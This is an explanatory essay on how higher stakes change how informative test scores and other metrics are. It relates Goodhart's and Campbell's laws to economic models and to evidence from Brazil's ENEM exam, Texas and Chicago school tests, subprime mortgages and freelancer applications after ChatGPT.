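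Studying can also change the quality the observer wants to measure. If every added point is real knowledge, and the observer wants to know what pupils know now, the score measures it perfectly at any stakes. More realistically, only a fraction φ (phi) of each added point is real knowledge, and the rest is exam technique. Quality is then η + φmβγ. If η and γ are uncorrelated, R² falls as the stakes rise, but never below 4φ/(1 + φ)². That minimum is 0.89 if half of each added point is real, and 0.33 if a tenth is. If the stakes rise further, R² rises again, because differences in how much pupils have studied outweigh their initial differences. This recovery depends on φ staying constant, but pupils probably learn less from later practice papers than from earlier ones.

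The table lists the direction of the effect in each case, starting from low stakes.

| Condition | Effect of higher stakes on informativeness |
|---|---|
| Everyone games equally well, with room at the top of the scale | None |
| Everyone games equally well, but scores bunch at a maximum | Falls, possibly to zero |
| Strong candidates also game better (ρ > 0) | Falls, but less |
| Weak candidates game better (ρ < 0) | Falls further, though the weight on the score may rise at first |
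| The observer also values gaming ability | Rises until mβ = κ/(1 − κ), then falls |
| Some people don't try when nothing depends on the score | Rises as they start to try, then falls as gaming takes over |
| Part of each added point is real learning | Falls to a minimum, then may rise; the learning also has value of its own |

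## Is this the same as Goodhart's law or Campbell's law?

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A similar remark, Campbell's law, concerns social statistics. Both are older than the economic models above and overlap with them. But each also makes claims that the models don't support, and neither mentions that people differ in how well they game a score.

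### Goodhart and the money supply

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply, which they hoped would be easier to manage. Of the several measures of the money supply, each bank chose the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls the episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018). He accepts that the upheavals of 1973–74, such as the oil shock, would have disturbed the figures anyway, but the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that had become targets. At a conference in Sydney, he said that any statistical regularity would "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant the remark as a joke, and says he based it on only limited observation.

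Some of what Goodhart saw could have happened even if nobody had reacted to the targets. When a central bank picks the measure with the best past record, that record is partly due to luck. The luck won't last, so the measure will tend to fall further below its past record than the measures the bank passed over.

The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) extended the joke. It said the British government had set such an absurd target for sterling M3, a measure of money, that nobody would pay attention to the target, so by Goodhart's law the measure should become reliable again. The model also implies this, because people don't game a score that the observer ignores.

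Goodhart's case differs from an exam because a central bank follows one number over time and has no candidates to compare. It can also stop using the intermediate number. The essay *Goodhart as epistemologist* treats gaming as a wider and more complicated problem, and takes the lesson of Goodhart's case to be that you should target the thing you care about. It notes that most central banks now target inflation itself. A university can't do the same, because it can't observe how well applicants will do before it admits them.

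Keith Hoskin extended Goodhart's law to targets of every kind in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). She was writing about the auditing of British universities, and her example was the 2:1, the second-highest class of British degree. The more a 2:1 becomes the expected result, the less it distinguishes one student from another. The grade loses information because nearly everyone gets it, as when exam scores bunch at 100, so the loss doesn't require differences in how much students game it.

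### Campbell and social statistics

Donald Campbell was an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), he noticed the problem before Goodhart did, and the two came to it independently. The usual source is *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), which a journal republished in 1979. Its two "pessimistic laws" are that the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely the number is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should be tracking.

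His example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes police solve, illustrates both. Under pressure to raise the rate, some police departments didn't record complaints until they had solved them, which made the number wrong. They also rewarded burglars for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more crimes, possibly including some he hadn't committed. This harmed the justice system as well as the statistic.

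Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence. Once the scores become the goal, he argued, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status", and the teaching suffers too. In an experiment in Texarkana, firms whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell added that entrance examinations have similar biases.

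### Three claims that people run together

Someone who cites either law may mean that a statistical relation stops holding once people act on it, that a score loses information, or that the activity being scored gets worse. These often happen together, but they don't have to.

Goodhart's wording describes a relation that breaks down. Frankel and Kartik take his phrase "control purposes" to mean using an estimate to make decisions. The employer worked out her forecasting rule when nothing depended on the score. If all four candidates then learn to add 10 points, her rule is wrong for each of them, so the relation has broken down, though the score is as informative as before. If only B and D add 10 points, the score loses information. But B and D are no worse at the job than they were, so the activity itself hasn't suffered, apart from the effort they wasted.

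The activity can also get worse while the score stays fully informative. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks, or with one task that has several aspects. When an employer rewards the tasks that are easy to measure, workers take effort away from the rest. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores.

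Suppose each class has ten hours of lessons a week, divided between arithmetic, which the test covers, and reasoning, which it doesn't. In each subject, a pupil learns an amount equal to the square root of the hours taught, plus an amount that depends on the pupil's talent and is the same for both subjects. With five hours each, lessons add 2.24 in each subject, or 4.47 in total. If teachers' pay then depends on test scores and they all switch to nine hours of arithmetic and one of reasoning, lessons add 3 and 1, or 4 in total. Scores go up, but pupils learn less. The scores still rank pupils perfectly from weakest to strongest, because the change was the same for everyone.

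If only some teachers switch, their pupils score 0.76 higher than equally talented pupils elsewhere but have learned 0.47 less. The score then misleads anyone who compares pupils from different classes. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the score loses information because people respond to the reward by different amounts.

### How close Campbell's law comes to the stakes result

Goodhart and the slogan compare a number that is a target with one that is not. Campbell's "the more ... the more" makes the effect a matter of degree, as the stakes result does, and that makes it the closest of the wordings. (The web forum LessWrong's *Goodhart's law* comes close in another way, with a version in which a target will "lose the information content that would qualify it" for the role.)

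One of Campbell's examples compares two levels of stakes. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before Campbell wrote. In the model's terms, votes were harder to manipulate, but their higher stakes outweighed that. The comparison is suggestive at best, because votes and census returns differ in many other ways. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal".

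The alexwlchan blog post *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* distinguishes Goodhart's law, which is about the value of a measure, from Campbell's, which is about the pressure and corruption the measure causes. This leaves out the half of Campbell's claim that matters most here, that the indicator itself becomes less reliable. The result about stakes covers only that half. Frankel and Kartik assume that gaming produces nothing useful, that it does not change what the right decision about a person would be, and that the observer cares only about accuracy. Their model therefore excludes harm to the process being measured, such as a false confession that shortens a burglar's sentence.

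The basic model can include the damage if φ, the fraction of each added point that is real learning, can be negative. Each added point then does harm. Suppose the four candidates are pupils, and B and D again add 10 points by drilling, but the drilling takes time from proper study, so each of them loses 5 points of knowledge. The scores are still 50, 60, 60 and 70, but knowledge is now 50, 45, 60 and 55. Average knowledge has fallen by 2.5 points, and R² is 0.10 instead of 0.50. Both of Campbell's laws then hold, and the harm to learning makes the loss of information much worse.

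Campbell's law refers to pressure, but in the linear model pressure makes a score less informative only if people respond to it by different amounts. Doubling the stakes in that model from k = 1 to k = 2, with the weight on the score at its fixed point both times, cuts R² from 0.68 to 0.50. That loss is serious but far from the collapse in Goodhart's wording. Of the cases above, only the pass-fail test collapses completely.

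Neither law allows for the opposite effect, in which higher stakes make a score more informative. American students left fewer PISA questions blank when they were paid. This suggests that low stakes can make a test less trustworthy, whereas Campbell's law, read literally, implies that a test nobody cares about should be the most trustworthy.

### Other mechanisms with the same names

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures that people call Goodhart's law into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Economists often add the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This does not imply lost information or worse outcomes, since an economist who re-estimates the relation under the new policy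 may find it as strong as before.

| Mechanism | What happens | Lost information? | Worse outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes result | People game the score by different amounts | Yes | Not in the basic model |
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | Only among those chosen | No, but they fall short of their scores |
| Extremal | The usual relation fails at extreme scores | Yes, at the extremes | Possibly |
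| Causal | The user of the score intervenes and breaks its link with the goal | Usually | Not necessarily |
| Adversarial | Other people act on the score for their own ends | Usually | Often |
| Multitask | Effort moves to whatever the score measures | Only if people shift by different amounts | Yes |
| Lucas critique | Behaviour changes with the policy | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

The regressional kind occurs even without gaming, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no one who uses an imperfect measure can avoid it. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, luck on the day adds an independent error of the same size, and both are normally distributed. The score then predicts half the variation in quality (R² = 0.5). If an employer hires the top-scoring tenth, their scores will average about 25 points above the mean, but their quality only about 12 points above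 it. She has still hired well, but the score predicts only about 14% of the variation in quality among her hires, because their scores are similar. A university that checks its entrance exam only on the students it admitted will find a similarly weak relation, and might wrongly blame coaching.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal kind with wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limits. Predictions of storm damage based on these readings will be most wrong in the worst storms. The causal kind can arise when a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may then agree less than before, even if the pupils are no worse off, because the scores had agreed partly due to differences in test-taking skill.

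The stakes result belongs with the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider closest to Campbell's law. This kind includes what they call "cobra effects", in which a reward leads people to raise the measure in a way its designer had overlooked. The University of Bonn (2023) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid citizens for every rat tail they delivered. Live rats without tails soon appeared in the city, presumably spared so that they could breed, and some people set up rat farms. The number of tails no longer measured how many rats the city had lost, and the reward encouraged people to produce more rats.

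The researchers at Bonn believe that all such failures happen because using a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from its purpose. Even if they are right, the right correction depends on the mechanism. The employer who chose lucky candidates can correct her forecasts by halving each person's lead over the average, because changing her rule doesn't change the luck. If candidates are gaming the score, they will adjust to the new rule, so she has to find a fixed point or commit to a different weight.

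### Are the laws too vague to test?

Because the two names cover so many mechanisms, a critic could fairly object that almost any disappointing statistic confirms one law or the other. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that nobody stated the original laws formally and that their meaning has become ambiguous. The names are still gaining new meanings. Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies the multitask model to AI, uses "Goodhart regime" for gaming within an evaluation system and "Campbell regime" for damaging the evaluation system itself.

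Taken literally, Goodhart's wording is false. The blog post *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013) offers hand-washing as a counterexample. People who washed their hands more had fewer infections before governments promoted hand-washing, and this remained true afterward because the extra washing also removes germs. If a government instead rewarded restaurants for *reporting* that their staff washed their hands, the reports would probably become less reliable.

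Campbell's law is so broad that it is hard to find a case where it doesn't apply. Nonpartisan Education's *Campbell's Law is like Campbell's Soup* (2013) argues that even "no-stakes" tests give administrators reasons to cheat. They may, for example, reuse the same questions every year and then boast about the rising scores. Teachers' own grades are open to corruption too, so citing the law can't settle whether a school system should abolish an exam.

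This objection holds against the slogans, but a test can show more exact versions to be false. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), for instance, defines separate outcomes according to whether a proxy stays correlated with the goal and whether the goal itself still improves. The stakes result can also be tested, by giving the same exam to similar students at two levels of stakes and comparing how well the scores predict something the exam cannot affect. If students differ in gaming ability, and that ability is unrelated to quality, higher stakes should lower the R² of that prediction.

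The exceptions make the model harder to test. If R² rises instead of falling, a defender can reply that gaming ability must have been worth having, or that students hadn't been trying before. Deciding this only after seeing the result makes the model as hard to refute as Campbell's law. To avoid that, a researcher can specify in advance which students should gain most from higher stakes, such as those who can pay for coaching, and whether coaching should help them later. Unlike either law, the model then also predicts that scores should become a better guide to who had coaching as the stakes rise.

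## What happened when a Brazilian school test became an admission exam?

In *Stakes and Signals* (2024), Germán Reyes, Evan Riehl and Ruqing Xu compared similar Brazilian students who took the same exam, some when it mainly assessed their schools and others when it decided admission to the country's most selective universities. They then checked how well the scores predicted who would stay in college and graduate.

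### One exam at two levels of stakes

Brazil's government created the ENEM (Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio, or national high school exam) in 1998 to inform the public about how well high schools were doing, and many final-year students took it for that reason alone. In 2009 the education ministry redesigned it for university admissions, with 180 multiple-choice questions and an essay over two days.

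A high ENEM score could earn a student a place at one of 59 federal universities, which charge no tuition and admit students purely on exam scores. Each university had previously set its own entrance exam and could decide when to switch to the ENEM. Some switched at once, while others waited five years or more. About four in five federal university students study in their home state, so how much the ENEM mattered to a student depended on where she lived and when she finished school.

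Reyes, Riehl and Xu use these differences in timing in a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one place with the change in another over the same period. Between the 2012 and 2013 exams, the share of new federal university students who got in through the ENEM rose from 9% to 89% in the state of Pará and stayed at 12% in Santa Catarina. A harder exam or a national trend could change scores in both states, but if scores changed more in Pará, the higher stakes are a likely reason. The full analysis combines all 27 states, and its estimates are for a rise in that share from zero to 100%.

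The design works only if scores in the two groups of states would otherwise have moved in parallel, and a change in who took the exam would break that assumption. The number of ENEM takers grew enormously once the exam could get them into a university. The researchers therefore kept only final-year students at schools that appeared in the government's performance reports every year from 2005 to 2015, where about 70% of students took the exam on average. This left 2.5 million students at 3,276 schools. In this group, neither the number of exam takers nor their family background changed noticeably when the stakes rose. These students were better off and scored higher than the typical ENEM taker, so the results may not apply to everyone who took the exam.

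The ENEM was only relatively "low stakes" before the local universities switched to it, since a score could already help a student get a scholarship, a loan or a place in another state. Students who wanted a place at a federal university were already preparing for that university's own exam, so the switch moved the reward from one exam to another, and much of the preparation probably moved with it.

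### Who gained points

Private high schools in Brazil serve a small and mostly well-off minority, and many of them build their teaching around entrance exams. When the stakes were low, their students outscored public school students by 1.23 standard deviations on average. The switch to an admission exam widened this gap by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 9%. Private school students' scores rose by about 0.10, while public school students' scores barely changed. The gaps by race, family income and mother's education also widened, but the gap between boys and girls did not.

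Students with more coaching gained more. Reyes, Riehl and Xu matched their schools to lists published by four test preparation companies. The schools on these lists had scored slightly below other private schools when the stakes were low, and they made up most of that difference after the stakes rose. The score gap between students who had taken a preparation course and those who hadn't grew from 0.37 to about 0.60 standard deviations. The question about courses is missing for many students, and it didn't distinguish between courses for different exams. The score thus became a better guide to who had been coached, as the model predicts.

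The gap widened by 0.08 standard deviations in the first year, using a slightly different measure of the stakes. Four years later, it was still 0.05 standard deviations wider than before. The researchers suggest that public schools may have been slower to adapt their teaching.

### What the scores predicted

Most of the predictions got better when the stakes rose, even though the scores now depended more on coaching. The popular version of Goodhart's law implies that they should have got worse. The table gives the correlation between the average ENEM score and later outcomes when the stakes were low, and how much it changed when they rose. The last column gives R², the squared correlations.

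| Outcome | Correlation at low stakes | Change | Change among students in the same programme | R², low to high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in any college | 0.372 | +0.036 | – | 13.8% to 16.6% |
| Earned a degree by 2019 | 0.257 | +0.033 | +0.038 | 6.6% to 8.4% |
| Still in college after three years | 0.142 | +0.033 | +0.043 | 2.0% to 3.1% |
| Finished the programme within five years | 0.071 | +0.044 | +0.035 | 0.5% to 1.3% |
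| Share of college credits completed | 0.214 | +0.003 | +0.014 | 4.6% to 4.7% |
| Hourly wage | 0.200 | +0.046 | +0.027 | 4.0% to 6.1% |
| Logarithm of hourly wage | 0.362 | −0.029 | −0.001 | 13.1% to 11.1% |

Reyes, Riehl and Xu put the improvement in predicting who stays in college and graduates at roughly 10 to 30 percent. The score's correlation with finishing on time rose by 62 percent, but from a very low base. Even after the improvement, the score predicted little about which college students would finish.

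Enrolment is the least convincing of these outcomes. Once a high ENEM score can get a student into a free university, scores will predict enrolment better even if they contain no new information about the student. The same objection applies less strongly to graduation, because a better score may get a student into a college where more people graduate. So the researchers also compared students taking the same subject at the same college, and the correlations still rose.

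This comparison is also imperfect because admission rules affect who ends up in the same programme. But a programme that admits by ENEM score will tend to get students with similar scores, which by itself should lower the correlation among them. So this selection probably worked against the finding.

Brazil has only 27 states, which makes it easy to overstate how certain the results are. A stricter calculation designed for small numbers of groups weakens the evidence for an overall change in graduation. Under that calculation, chance alone would produce a change as large about 14% of the time. The evidence within programmes is stronger, with a probability of 3% or less for earning a degree, finishing on time and staying three years.

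The wage results point in opposite directions depending on whether the analysis uses wages or their logarithms, which give less weight to very high earners. Wage records cover 2016 to 2018, when many of the students were still in college, and include only about a quarter of the sample. In an October 2023 draft of *Stakes and Signals*, the researchers reported some evidence that high-stakes scores predicted earnings better, but by June 2024 they called the results inconclusive. The figures here are from June 2024, and Reyes's CV of August 2026 lists neither a newer version nor a journal publication.

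### Exam tricks or broader skills?

The ENEM's designers label each question by the skill it tests, so the researchers could use every student's answers to compare gains across skills. In mathematics, private school students pulled further ahead in all seven topic areas, by between 1.3 percentage points (algebra) and 3.6 points (proportions), and in 29 of 30 narrower skills. If their schools had mainly taught tricks, the gains should have been concentrated on a few types of question.

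The researchers also compared the ENEM mathematics questions with a popular study guide from one test preparation company. Private school students gained about as much on questions the guide didn't cover as on questions it did.

Reyes, Riehl and Xu found that students who got an average question right were about 5 percentage points more likely to be in college three years later than students who got it wrong. This difference tended to be larger for questions testing the skills on which private school students had gained most. They conclude that preparation for the ENEM built or revealed abilities that are useful at college.

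The second part of this evidence is weaker than the first. The link between gains and predictive power appears in mathematics and language but not in the natural or social sciences. It also depends partly on how hard the questions were. Adjusting for the share of students who answered correctly removes about three-quarters of the link for staying in college three years, but less of it for finishing on time and for wages. The question data show fairly clearly that the gains were broad, but they don't show what caused them.

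### Information about students or about their schools?

Wealthy parents can pay for exam preparation and support a student through college. A score that reflects wealth more strongly may therefore predict graduation better without providing more information about the student's own abilities.

Reyes, Riehl and Xu checked this by comparing students of similar background. Allowing for type of school, family income, parents' education and race removes 37% of the improvement in predicting who stays three years, and 60% for finishing within five years. They stress that the rest is information a university could not have got from an applicant's background. That conclusion is reasonably secure for staying three years, but for finishing on time or earning a degree, the remaining improvement is too small to distinguish from zero.

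The increase in predictive power is even smaller among students from the same high school. The score's correlation with staying three years rises by 0.006 instead of 0.033, and its correlation with finishing on time by 0.008 instead of 0.044. Both within-school estimates are imprecise, so a moderate improvement remains possible. Still, they suggest that much of the score's added information about college students was about the kind of school they came from. This weakens the most attractive explanation, that high stakes reveal which students are hard-working. Hard-working and lazy students attend the same schools, so if the exam had become much better at telling them apart, it should also have become clearly better at predicting outcomes within a school.

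### Did students simply try harder?

Some students may have put little effort into the ENEM when it only assessed their school, like the unpaid American students in the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, and may have started to try once it counted for admission.

Several findings fit this explanation. Trying harder raises performance on all kinds of questions, including those that no study guide covers. It can also raise scores in the first year, before schools have time to rewrite their courses. The size of the effect is plausible too, since the money in the American experiment raised scores about twice as much as the higher stakes did for Brazilian private school students. Most public school students scored far below what a federal university required, so a few extra points would not have got them in. They had less reason to make the effort, and their scores didn't rise.

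Reyes, Riehl and Xu accept that effort may be part of the explanation and say they can't observe it. Schools that specialise in exam preparation had larger gains, which suggests that effort isn't the whole explanation, though students at those schools may also have wanted the places more and so tried harder.

The order of the questions might help to separate the two explanations. In *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023), Reyes found that the same question predicts later outcomes less well when it comes late in an exam, which he attributes to mental fatigue. If higher stakes mainly kept students concentrating, the gains in scores and predictive power should both appear mostly towards the end of the exam, whereas preparation should help throughout. *Stakes and Signals* breaks the gains down by topic and skill, but not by position in the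 exam.

### Does this contradict the model?

The ENEM results contradict the popular form of Goodhart's law but not Frankel and Kartik's result, which is about how well a score predicts the natural score. Graduation is a different quantity, and it may also depend on whatever makes people good at preparing for exams, in which case the observer would value gaming ability too.

The model's main claim can't be tested directly, because nobody knows what the students in the high-stakes years would have scored with nothing at stake. The low-stakes scores come from different students in other years, and they aren't purely natural scores either, because many of those students had been preparing for a different entrance exam. The ENEM may well have become less informative about natural scores even though it became more informative about graduation.

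Reyes, Riehl and Xu set out how a score can come to predict success better, in a small model of their own. In the notation used so far, a student's score is η when the stakes are low and η + g when they are high, where g is the number of points she adds by preparing. (Luck on the day also affects the score, but it doesn't change the argument.) Her success at college is

aη + bg + cw + v,

where w is her family's wealth and status, v is everything else that matters, and a, b and c are the weights on the first three. Preparation adds to success only when it takes place, so g is zero at low stakes. The covariance between score and success then rises with the stakes if

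c·Cov(w, g) + (a + b)·Cov(η, g) + Cov(v, g) + b·Var(g) > 0.

The first three terms are positive if the students who prepare most come from wealthier families, would have scored well anyway, or have other strengths that help at college, respectively. The last term is positive if preparation teaches something useful. The results for family background suggest that the first term is positive. The ENEM's designers hoped the last would be, since they meant the exam to match school and college courses better than many of the old entrance exams did. The data can't fully separate the terms, because nobody observes η or v.

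Gaming also spreads the scores more widely, which lowers the correlation. The researchers left this effect out of the condition for simplicity. In the basic model all four terms are zero, and the wider spread alone makes the score less informative, so a positive sum is not enough to make a score more informative. In Brazil the correlations themselves rose, so whatever connected preparation with success more than made up for any extra spread.

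The result may depend on what the ENEM replaced. Students had been preparing for the universities' own exams, and the switch may have led them to study material that was more useful at college. If so, the improvement came partly from a better syllabus, and raising the stakes of a narrower test might not produce a similar improvement.

### The cost for public school students

The test's predictions improved, but the score gap between rich and poor students also widened. Reyes, Riehl and Xu illustrate the increase with a private school student whose low-stakes score would have just qualified him for a programme of middling selectivity in his state. The estimated increase in the gap would move him up to the cut-off for a programme at the 58th percentile of selectivity. The number of places did not grow, so when one applicant moves up, another has to move down.

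The comparison is between ENEM scores with and without the pressure of admissions. It implies that a university can't use the gap in scores on a low-stakes test to predict the gap once it starts admitting students by that test. It doesn't show that public school students lost places when the universities adopted the ENEM, because the old entrance exams also rewarded preparation.

The researchers describe this as a trade-off between equality and information. Brazilian universities manage it by reserving places for public school, low-income and Black applicants and choosing the highest scorers within each group. Because these universities already take background into account, they benefit only from the information the score adds to it. By the estimates above, this benefit is clearly smaller than the overall improvement, and for graduation it may be close to zero.

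## What do other scores show when more rides on them?

The ENEM study could check exam scores against what students went on to do. Most studies of other scores measure something easier, such as whether the average rose. But a higher average is not evidence that the score lost information, because everyone may have gained equally.

To support the result about stakes, a study must show that a score predicts quality less well across people when more depends on it, and that this happens because people game it by different amounts. Reyes, Riehl and Xu describe *Stakes and Signals* as the first paper on school testing to compare high-stakes and low-stakes scores directly using longer-run outcomes.

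### School tests in the United States

In the 1990s, Texas attached serious consequences to a state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Students had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of students across the country and has no consequences for them or their teachers.

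Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' NAEP reading scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country. On the TAAS, gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 across groups. Texas clearly outpaced the nation on NAEP in only one comparison, fourth-grade mathematics, and even there the TAAS gains were much larger than the NAEP gains. NAEP covers somewhat different material. Students also have little reason to try hard on it, but Klein and colleagues point out that low effort should be much the same every year, so it can't explain why scores improved more on one test than on the other.

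These averages are good evidence that scores were inflated, but not that they had become worse at telling students apart. The comparison between racial groups comes closer to showing the latter. The gap between Black and white students widened slightly on NAEP but shrank on the TAAS, where by 1998 it was about half the size of the NAEP gap. This suggests that inflation was greater for the group with lower NAEP scores, which is the more harmful pattern in the model. Klein and colleagues think it plausible that schools with many poor and minority students spent more class time on TAAS preparation. The TAAS gap may also have narrowed because some students already answered nearly every question correctly and had little room to improve.

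Score inflation also occurred outside Texas. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) asked Kentucky teachers what explained the initial gains on their state's test. The teachers credited test preparation and familiarity much more than improved knowledge or skills. Koretz and Barron examined the gains themselves in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), which Klein and colleagues cite among the studies that found inflation. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, the economist Brian Jacob compared state tests with NAEP and found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

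Jacob also studied Chicago, where pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a year. Those who fell short had to attend a six-week summer school, according to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. In a 2005 paper, Jacob found that Iowa test scores rose sharply under this policy, but that younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state exam.

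### Unequal gaming between schools and classrooms

Klein and colleagues tested more directly how informative scores were, though only in 20 Texas schools. They gave about 2,000 fifth-graders a multiple-choice science test, an open-ended mathematics test and a test of hands-on science experiments a few weeks after the students had taken the TAAS. If the TAAS measured general competence, students and schools that did well on it should also have done well on the other tests.

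| Tests compared | Correlation across students | Correlation across school averages |
|---|---|---|
| The three other tests with one another | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| TAAS mathematics with the other tests | 0.46 to 0.48 | −0.07 to 0.03 |
| TAAS reading with the other tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| TAAS mathematics with TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Individual students' TAAS scores agreed with their scores on the other tests nearly as well as those tests agreed with one another, but the agreement almost vanished when school averages were compared. TAAS scores were therefore still of some use to a teacher comparing two pupils, but of very little use to an official comparing two of these schools.

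Both findings can hold at once because schools differed much less than pupils did. The standard deviations that Klein and colleagues report imply that differences between school averages made up only about 8% of the variation in TAAS mathematics scores. If some schools drilled their pupils for the TAAS and others didn't, the drilling could badly distort comparisons between schools while barely affecting comparisons between pupils. TAAS mathematics scores also agreed far better with TAAS reading scores than with scores on the other mathematics test. This could be because both TAAS scores partly measured preparation for the TAAS, though tests with the same format often agree closely anyway.

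With only 20 schools, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.44. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from these schools, which came from one part of the state. In reply, Lorence's *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited* used data on all eligible Texas students and found moderate to high correlations between the TAAS and another set of reading and mathematics tests. His analysis of school averages also supported the TAAS. The near-zero correlations were therefore probably not typical of Texas. This doesn't rule out harm from high stakes, however, because the TAAS might have agreed even better with other tests if less had depended on it.

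*Rotten Apples* (2003) provides direct evidence that gaming differs between classrooms. Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers or administrators, using the answers that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave to every question on the Iowa test from 1993 to 2000. One sign was a class whose scores jumped one year and then stalled or fell the next, as they would if the pupils had never learned the material. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of questions, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. These two signs are largely unrelated in honest classrooms, so a class that shows both is a likely case of cheating.

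Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. When they retested some classes under conditions that made cheating impossible, scores dropped sharply in the classes they had suspected and held up in the others. After new leadership raised the stakes of the test in 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or high-achieving ones. Higher stakes thus widened the differences in gaming between classrooms, as the model assumes.

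How much information such cheating destroys depends on whether the score is meant to compare individual pupils or groups of them. Suppose the Iowa test would otherwise measure knowledge perfectly, and cheating adds one standard deviation to every score in 5% of classrooms, chosen at random. For individual pupils, R² falls only from 1 to 0.95. For class averages, it falls to about 0.6 if these vary as little as the school averages in Texas did. Accountability systems reward and punish schools, so they rely on comparisons of group averages, which a little cheating damages more than comparisons of pupils.

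Some of what schools did under pressure was useful. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2013) found that Texas high schools at risk of the lowest rating raised their students' scores on high-stakes exams, and that those students were later more likely to finish a degree. American school tests therefore offer strong evidence that stakes inflate scores, good evidence that they inflate them unequally, and only patchy evidence on how well the scores predict other outcomes.

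### Mortgages and company accounts

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders sold more and more of their subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) to investors. The investors saw each borrower's credit score and a few other figures, but not what a loan officer might learn in conversation, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied these mortgages from 1997 to 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they increasingly set interest rates by the reported figures alone, and the rates became worse predictors of default. Statistical models from the early years also underestimated defaults in the later years, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

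This is a real loss of predictive power, but it was mainly lenders who changed their behaviour. A credit score can predict less even if no borrower games it. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, and 80 of them have a 5% chance of default while the other 20, whose jobs are insecure, have a 30% chance. A lender who keeps the loans turns those 20 away, and 5% of its borrowers default. A lender who plans to sell the loans accepts everyone, and 10% default. An investor can re-estimate the model to get the 10% average right, but still can't tell which borrowers have insecure jobs. The stakes had risen for lenders, because the price they could get for a loan now depended on the reported figures. But the episode is not evidence that borrowers differ in their ability to game the score.

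Company accounts allow a test of another part of the theory, the idea that hidden differences in incentives make reports hard to interpret. In 2006, new American rules required companies to disclose more about how they paid their executives, which told investors more about what managers stood to gain from a high share price. Zheng and Zou (2017), in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*, used the fact that the rules took effect at different times for different companies. They found that share prices responded more strongly to reported earnings once the rules applied, mostly at companies that made a profit. This supports the idea and matches the prediction of Fischer and Verrecchia's model, but it doesn't show what happens when the incentives themselves grow.

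### Job applications after ChatGPT

A score can also become easier to game while the reward stays the same, which in the model has the same effect as higher stakes. This happened to written job applications after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief proposal. Their data cover 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. The average winning price was $113 before ChatGPT and $108 afterwards, so the reward for a good proposal hardly changed.

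Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade proposals on a scale from 0 to 18. Most points were for showing that the freelancer had read the job post and understood the task, and the rest were for qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. They also measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half, but freelancers who spent longer wrote more closely tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

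| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of grades | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that helps a freelancer as much as a grade one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
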